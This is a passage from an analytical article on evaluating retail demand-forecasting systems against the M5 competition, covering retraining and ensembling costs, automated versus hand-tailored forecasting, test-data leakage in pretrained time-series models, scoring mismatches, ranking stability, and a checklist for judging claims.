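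Retraining every month instead of every week cut costs by almost 75% for the tree and regression models, but sometimes by less than 30% for neural networks. Zanotti also estimated the annual cost for a retailer about the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in each of 5,000 stores. At $3.50 per hour of computing, the average was about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. A system that never retrains trains only once, so most of the $250,000 must be for producing forecasts.

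These savings depend on stable demand. Zanotti says demand was stable in both data sets, so a retailer can't use the results to predict how long a model would remain useful after a sudden change in shopping habits. Zanotti suggests monitoring the errors and retraining when they exceed a threshold, which software could do automatically. The tests also kept each model's settings fixed, so they don't show how often an automated pipeline should repeat its search.

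*On the stability of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) found that less retraining also often makes forecasts more consistent from one update to the next. If the forecast of Saturday's juice sales changes from 300 bottles on Monday to 360 on Tuesday and 290 on Wednesday, a store may change its order twice unnecessarily.

Averaging models makes frequent retraining more expensive. *The cost of ensembling*, also by Zanotti, reports computing times for the M5 products with weekly retraining. The last column scales these times up to the same Walmart-sized retailer at the same price.

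| Method | Error (RMSSE, compared with a week earlier) | Hours for the test year | Annual cost at Walmart's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.760 | 3.2 | $0.4 million |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 0.739 | 4.3 | $0.5 million |
| LightGBM | 0.755 | 12.3 | $1.5 million |
| Average of the two most accurate models | 0.741 | 16.6 | $2.1 million |
| Average of the five most accurate models | 0.748 | 30.6 | $3.8 million |
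| Average of the five fastest models | 0.750 | 21.1 | $2.6 million |

XGBoost alone was slightly more accurate than any of the averages, and it used a quarter as much computing as the least demanding average in the table that came close to its accuracy. But a company can't be sure in advance which single model will do best. Averaging also slightly improved the forecasts of the range of likely sales.

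### Forecasting for all of Walmart

Seaman and Bowman (2022) write in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart* that the contest closely parallels the difficulties of forecasting in industry. However, the M5 data amounted to less than 0.1% of Walmart's worldwide data, according to Lokad's Vermorel in *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition*. Vermorel considers a small data set fair in a contest because it lets people enter even very inefficient methods.

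Lokad guesses that Walmart has more than 100 million combinations of product and store, while Petropoulos and colleagues give 2 billion. The larger number comes from multiplying about 200,000 products by more than 10,000 stores, which counts every product as sold in every store.

Wellens and colleagues calculate that the winning method would need 231,000 models for Walmart's 10,500 stores, even if each store sold only the 3,049 products in M5. For a smaller retailer with 1,000 stores, each selling 100,000 products, they estimate that retraining a similar system every two weeks would take about 867,000 machine-hours and cost $686,000 a year. Cutting training time by 25% would save $171,000.

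The cost works out to about 0.7 cents a year for each product in each store. Zanotti's estimates are lower, at less than 0.1 cents for a single model and about 0.2 cents for an average of several.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lokad says its retail customers typically allow about two hours a day to update their forecasts. If the companion contest's winning system needs 40 CPU-hours for M5 and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of series, it would need about 131,000 CPU-hours for 100 million series, and some 66,000 processors to finish in two hours. Lokad thinks this is possible but says managing the computers would require a dedicated team. Lokad has a commercial interest in simpler models, since it used one in M5, but the daily deadline constrains any method.

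### When the automated system is worth it

The following example compares the two approaches for a company with one or more data sets about the size of M5, each of which might cover one country or one chain of shops. The labour figures are invented. The accuracy figures are the 50th-placed team's result and a rough estimate for Google's entry, both compared with ES_bu, the automatic exponential smoothing benchmark.

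| Assumption | Automated | Hand-tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the software, once | $30,000 | – |
| Analyst's time per data set, at $75 an hour | 20 hours, $1,500 | 400 hours, $30,000 |
| Computing per data set, at 2.5 cents per CPU-hour | 1,000 CPU-hours, $25 | 5,000 CPU-hours, $125 |
| Error compared with ES_bu | 9% lower | 14% lower |

Tailoring costs $28,600 more for each data set but avoids the $30,000 for setting up the software. It also reduces the error by five more percentage points. If n is the number of data sets and v is the value of one percentage point for one data set over the life of the system, tailoring is worth it when:

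5 × v > 28,600 − 30,000 ÷ n

| Data sets | Total cost, automated | Total cost, hand-tailored | Tailoring is worth it if one point is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31,525 | $30,125 | Anything at all |
| 2 | $33,050 | $60,250 | $2,720 |
| 10 | $45,250 | $301,250 | $5,120 |
| 100 | $182,500 | $3,012,500 | $5,660 |

The price of computing barely matters here. If it rose tenfold, the break-even value for ten data sets would increase by only $180.

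The value of a percentage point of accuracy matters far more, and it is very uncertain. Liang and Lu estimate that a 10% to 20% gain in accuracy raises revenue by 2% to 3%, which at the low end implies that one point adds 0.1%. If the retailer keeps a quarter of the extra revenue as profit and uses the system for one year, a point is worth 0.025% of annual sales. With ten data sets, tailoring then breaks even at about $20 million in annual sales per data set. Below that, the automated system is the better choice despite its larger errors.

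Lokad is much more sceptical, saying that even at a retailer as large as Walmart, cutting the companion contest's error measure by 5% would make almost no noticeable difference in dollars. If a point is worth only a tenth as much as in the example, the break-even rises to about $200 million in sales per data set.

The example also assumes that the analyst succeeds, although most M5 teams did not beat ES_bu. If success means matching the 50th-placed team and failure means only matching ES_bu, the chance of success must exceed 9/14, or about 64%, for tailoring to be more accurate on average than the automated system. A company without experienced forecasters should probably assume a lower chance, in which case automation is better on accuracy as well as cost once there are at least two data sets.

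A very large retailer has more reason to tailor its forecasts by hand, because the value of better forecasts grows in proportion to the number of shops and the analyst's work doesn't. Such a company can also run the automated system first and keep it as a fallback in case the tailoring project fails, since $31,525 is a small price for that protection.

Language models that write code could change the result by making tailoring cheaper. If they cut the analyst's work from 400 hours to 100 without changing accuracy, the break-even value for ten data sets would fall from $5,120 to $620 per point.

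## How to check that the comparison is fair

How much a company should spend on tailoring depends on how much more accurate tailored forecasts are, but published accuracy figures for M5 are often hard to compare. The share of teams that a system beat depends on which teams are counted, and its score depends on the month being forecast, the scaling and the number of attempts.

### Which teams count

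Google's 138th place puts its entry in the top 2.5% of the 5,507 teams, but many of those teams stopped competing before the end. Makridakis and colleagues count 2,939 teams that submitted forecasts only in the validation phase, 1,434 that submitted in both phases and 1,134 that entered during the test phase. So 2,568 teams were still active in June 2020, and 138th out of 2,568 is about the top 5.4%. Google's rank among the active teams may be slightly better than 138th, because some of the teams ahead of it may have submitted only in the validation phase.

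| Compared with | Teams | Google (138th) | Microsoft (about 55th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 5,507 | Top 2.5% | Top 1.0% |
| Teams active in the test phase | 2,568 | Top 5.4% | Top 2.1% |
| Teams that beat seasonal naive | 1,972 | Top 7.0% | Top 2.8% |
| Teams that beat ES_bu | 415 | Top 33% | Top 13% |

Counting only the active teams also makes people look better against simple methods. Of all teams, 7.5% beat the ES_bu benchmark, but the share could be as high as 16% among active teams.

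Even the active teams differed greatly in effort. Most M5 teams made a single submission, and 1,134 joined with a month or less left. M5 was the first Kaggle contest for 1,563 of the 7,092 participants, though 15 of these newcomers reached the top 100. The organisers didn't know how experienced most participants were, so nobody can work out where Google's entry would rank among professional forecasters.

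The gap between two scores is more informative than a percentile, because it stays the same however many casual entrants join.

### Whether the test sales were secret

Google forecast an unknown month, while Microsoft announced its result on 10 November 2021, more than 16 months after the contest closed.

Public answers can make a result look better than it should, even if nobody trains a model on them. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a system that would each average 0.60 over many months, a score that would have placed around 100th in M5. In any one month their scores differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the developer scores all 20 on the test month and publishes the best score, the expected result is 0.60 − 1.87 × 0.02, or about 0.563, which would have placed around 30th. With 100 versions it is about 0.550, or around 13th. These figures assume that the scores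 are independent, but versions of one system usually make similar errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

Microsoft's nearly default settings limited the opportunity for this kind of selection, but eric-t-wright doesn't give the number of runs. A company can also withhold a disappointing result, whereas a team that did badly in the live contest stayed on the leaderboard.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the configuration that scored 0.506 for the fine-tuned version of AME-TS, Amazon's pretrained model. They seem to have tried several. Their main text gives 20,000 fine-tuning steps, but an appendix gives 6,000 to 10,000, with a batch size that varies with the configuration. The choice would be fair if they based it on results from an earlier month, but not if they based it on the month that they scored.

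#### Test data in the training data

Developers of pretrained models take training data from the same public archives that supply the tests. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced the data behind 22 such models. Only 6% of the 401 data sets they identified had never been used to train any model. Overlaps are easy to miss because the same data set can have different names. One set of electricity records is called "Electricity" in two collections and "ECL" in a third. Wang and colleagues say that the pretraining data of many recent models include M5, so they avoided comparisons with those models.

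Meyer and colleagues distinguish direct leakage, in which the test series itself is in the training data, from indirect leakage, in which the training data include related series from the same dates. A model trained on German share prices during the crash of early 2020 has learned something about American share prices in the same weeks. Similarly, another American retailer's sales for June 2016 could reveal a heatwave that also affected Walmart.

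The dates therefore matter as much as the names. A model trained on M5 sales only up to 22 May 2016 has had no more Walmart data than the contestants. Its developers can fairly compare it with the M5 teams, though they can't claim that the data were new to it. If it was also trained on the next 28 days, its score may partly reflect memorized sales.

How much leakage improves test scores is uncertain. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which it improved them by more than 50%. But Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found little effect in a careful test on rainfall data. They compared Chronos forecasts for rain gauges in the model's training data with forecasts for nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. The gauges in the training data were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for this, they concluded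 that any advantage from training on those gauges was below 5.2% of the model's training loss, or 5.7% on a more cautious calculation.

They also planted copies of series in the training data of six models. Five needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast the copies noticeably better, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. They estimate that ordinary Chronos training shows the model each day of the rain records only about once.

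A pretrained model's score is therefore not necessarily heavily inflated. Fine-tuning is riskier, because it repeats the data far more often. With 20,000 steps of 16 examples each, AME-TS would have been trained on 320,000 examples, spread equally over the 12 aggregation levels. Level 1 contains only one series, total sales, so about 27,000 of the examples would have come from that series. If somebody left the test month in that data by mistake, the model could easily memorise it. There is no sign that this happened with AME-TS, but anyone who publishes results from a fine-tuned model should give the last date in the fine-tuning data.

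### Whether the days and the scaling match

Two WRMSSE scores are comparable only if they cover the same 28 days and use the same weights and scaling. Iyer and Dabbeeru report a score of 0.551 for their LightGBM model on what they call the competition's evaluation period. That score would have placed about 14th in the contest.

However, their table of data sets shows that they loaded sales only up to May 2016 and left out the organisers' test file. Their last held-out period lasts 84 days and starts in February 2016. An 84-day period ending on 22 May starts on 29 February, while one ending on 19 June, the last day of the contest data, starts on 28 March. The score of 0.551 therefore appears to cover 25 April to 22 May, the 28 days that M5 teams forecast in the validation phase.

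Ma and Fildes's two LightGBM models trained on all series scored 0.477 and 0.652 on that month, so 0.551 is an ordinary result for it. Iyer and Dabbeeru's model did worse over the full 84 days, averaging 0.618.

AME-TS is harder to place. Its scores for individual products are far outside the range of the 50 best M5 teams.

| Level | Top 50 teams | AME-TS, not trained on M5 | AME-TS, fine-tuned |
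|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (product) | 0.950–1.029 | 0.851 | 0.754 |
| 11 (product and state) | 0.917–0.968 | 0.860 | 0.781 |
| 12 (product and store) | 0.875–0.912 | 0.867 | 0.765 |

Without fine-tuning, AME-TS also shows an unusual pattern across levels. Its error rises from level 10 to level 11 and again to level 12, whereas the error of all 50 teams falls at each step. The error of ES_bu falls too, even though ES_bu works quite differently from most of the teams' methods. This suggests that the falling pattern comes from the test month and the scaling.

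Wang and colleagues don't say which 28 days or which denominator they used. A different month could explain part of the gap. When Ma and Fildes reran the winning method on five periods, it averaged 0.841 at level 12. Its official score for the test month was 0.884, so it must have averaged about 0.83 in the other four. A score of 0.867 would have been worse than that average, but 0.83 is still much worse than the fine-tuned model's 0.765.

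The denominator could explain more. M5 divides each error by the typical day-to-day change in sales since the product's first sale. Suppose a board game's sales changed by 1 unit a day for four years and by 2 units a day in the fifth. The average squared change is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 1.6, and its square root is 1.26. A forecast that is wrong by 2 units then scores 2 ÷ 1.26, or 1.58. If the denominator covered only the last year, the same forecast would score 2 ÷ 2, or 1. Pretrained models are often given only recent history, so a developer could calculate the denominator from that period by mistake. It is unknown whether this happened with AME-TS.

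The developer can check by running ES_bu and the seasonal naive forecast through the same scoring code. If they score close to 0.671 and 0.847 respectively, the days, weights and scaling almost certainly match the contest's. Nixtla's automatic exponential smoothing scored 0.672, which is good evidence that its scoring was right. In the winter periods that Iyer and Dabbeeru used, seasonal naive scored 1.146 rather than 0.847, so scores from those periods aren't comparable with the leaderboard's.

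The error measure must also distinguish between systems. In the rainfall data of Yang and colleagues, about 73% of days were dry, so the models' median forecasts were mostly zero. A common measure based on absolute errors gave the smallest Chronos model the same score as each larger one on at least 97% of the test windows. On slow-selling products, software could match an expert under such a measure simply because both forecast zero.

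### How much was luck

A fair test that covers only one month can still rank systems in the wrong order by chance. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this by randomly splitting the product-store series in half and ranking the methods on each half. They measured what they call rank stability by averaging the correlation between the two rankings over 76 splits.

For n methods, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

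where d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose five methods finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one half and B, D, A, E, C on the other. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3. The top five M5 entries averaged almost the same, 0.29, so a reshuffle of this size is typical for them.

Hewamalage and colleagues also split the test month into its first and last 14 days. The table gives both results for the top 50 teams.

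| Ranking by the official error measure | Two halves of the products | First and last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 levels together | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Total sales (level 1) | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Product and store (level 12) | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The official ranking for the first two weeks did not predict the ranking for the last two. Rankings would probably change less between whole months, since two weeks is a short test and the later days are also harder to forecast. The ranking at level 12 was much more stable, so it is a more reliable guide for a company that mainly needs forecasts for ordering individual products.

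Google's entry trailed the winner by more than the 50th-placed team did, so these results don't suggest that Google and the winner would often swap places. Hewamalage and colleagues themselves expect broad conclusions, such as the strength of tree models, to hold.

They also looked for a more reliable score. They tried combining only level 1 (total sales) and level 12 (each product in each store), and found that the ranking of the top 50 was almost as stable as at level 12 alone when total sales had a weight of about 0.05. At that weight, total sales would still count about 1,500 times as much as an average product in one store.

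The ranking of two systems can easily change with the test period. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's results, LightGBM narrowly beat a neural network over the four winter periods. The network did better over the following 84 days, scoring 0.595 to LightGBM's 0.618 (lower is better), but LightGBM did better over the last 28 of those days, scoring 0.551 to the network's 0.643.

Testing on more months makes the result depend less on luck. If the gap between two systems varies from month to month with a standard deviation of s, the average gap over m independent months has a standard error of s ÷ √m. With s = 0.05, the standard error is 0.05 for one month and about 0.014 for 12. Iyer and Dabbeeru warn that neighbouring periods are not fully independent, and that tests on four to six periods can easily miss real differences.

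#### "Magic" multipliers

Kaggle entrants argued about "magic numbers", constants that a team multiplies its forecasts by to raise or lower them. The second- and fifth-placed teams used such multipliers. A multiplier can correct a trend the model missed, or it can be a bet on next month's sales, and one month's result isn't enough to tell which it was.

Hewamalage and colleagues measured how much multipliers could change the ranking. For each method, they tried 500 values between 0 and 2 and kept the one with the lowest error on the test month. Under the official error measure, the correlation between the original and adjusted rankings was 0.98 at the product-store level but 0.62 for total sales.

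This experiment shows that the ranking on total sales depends heavily on a single number, the multiplier. If the only target were total sales over the whole month, the right multiplier would make any method perfect. For example, if a method forecasts 1 million units and the stores sell 1.1 million, multiplying the forecast by 1.1 removes the error. The experiment doesn't show how much the two teams gained from their own multipliers, because it used the actual sales being forecast.

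A fair test would score the experts' and the software's forecasts with and without their multipliers over several months. If an expert's multiplier helps in 10 out of 12 months, it probably reflects skill.

#### Choosing the final forecast

Of the 672 teams that made at least one submission better than ES_bu, only 415 chose such a submission as their final entry. The other 38% ended up with a forecast worse than ES_bu. Similarly, 2,685 teams made a submission that beat seasonal naive, but only 1,972 beat it with their final entry.

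Live entrants had to choose a submission before they knew how it would score, but a company testing its software later may not have to. If the company reports the best of several runs, it should compare that run with each team's best submission, which would probably lower the software's rank.

### Whether the result carries over

M5 covers ten stores of one retailer. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* compares the M5 data with 174,654 series from the grocer Corporación Favorita's stores in Ecuador and 7,248 from a Greek supermarket chain, and finds only minor differences. The Greek data run from April 2018 to May 2020 and include the first wave of COVID-19.

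The researchers described each series with 42 statistics, such as the share of days without sales, and placed similar series close together on a two-dimensional map. They divided the map into 900 squares and looked for squares that contained series from another retailer but none from M5. For Favorita, these squares made up 5.56% of the map and held 2.48% of Favorita's series. For the Greek chain, they made up 0.67% of the map and held 0.37% of the chain's series. The researchers therefore think the M5 findings can be relevant to other retailers.

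M5 seems to include examples of nearly every kind of series that the other two retailers have. But this test counts a square as covered if it contains a single M5 series, even when it contains thousands of Favorita's, so M5 could pass with a very different mix of products. The same study shows that the mix is very different.

| Type of series | M5 | Greek chain | Favorita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermittent (sells rarely, in steady amounts) | 73% | 30% | 25% |
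| Lumpy (sells rarely, in varying amounts) | 17% | 42% | 31% |
| Erratic (sells often, in varying amounts) | 3% | 18% | 21% |
| Smooth (sells often, in steady amounts) | 7% | 11% | 23% |

Suppose an automated pipeline has a 2% lower error than a hand-tailored system on intermittent series and a 4% higher error on all others. If every series counts equally, the pipeline is about 0.4% ahead with the M5 mix, but 2.2% behind with the Greek chain's mix and 2.5% behind with Favorita's. A company should therefore look at the results for each type of product and weight them by that type's share of its own range.

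The study also left out prices, promotions and other explanatory variables, and covered only retailers that sell mainly groceries in physical shops. Unlike Walmart, the other two retailers rely on promotions. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) rates M5's diversity and representativeness as moderate, which seems about right.

Experiments on more than one retailer give more direct evidence. Iyer and Dabbeeru applied the LightGBM settings they had found on M5 to Favorita. The model scored 0.450, against 0.448 with settings chosen for Favorita, so in this case the M5 settings carried over well.

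Products that a model has never seen are a bigger problem. Iyer and Dabbeeru kept a fifth of the M5 products out of LightGBM's training, then used the model to forecast them from their recent sales. The error on these products was 0.918, compared with 0.835 when the model had trained on them, and the forecasts added up to only 84% of actual sales. Most of the increase in error came from using the product identifier as an input, because the model had learned nothing about the new products' identifiers. Without that input, the error was 0.851 and the forecasts added up to 97% of sales. The leading M5 teams also used product identifiers, so a retailer that often changes its range should test new products separately.

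A company should also ask how the developers chose their test data. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models could appear best if somebody picked four favourable data sets.

### A checklist for new claims

Before accepting a claim that software matched expert forecasters, ask:

1. How many of the experts were still competing at the end, and how far apart were the scores?
2. Did the developers submit their forecasts before the sales became public? If not, how many versions did they run, and how did they choose one?
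3. What is the last date in the training data, including any pretraining and fine-tuning?
4. Do the days, weights and scaling match? For M5, does ES_bu score about 0.671 in the developers' own code?
5. Does the result hold over several months, ideally a full year, with and without multipliers?
6. Did both sides commit to one forecast before they saw the results?
7. How accurate is the software at the level where the company makes its decisions, on its own mix of products, promotions and new items?
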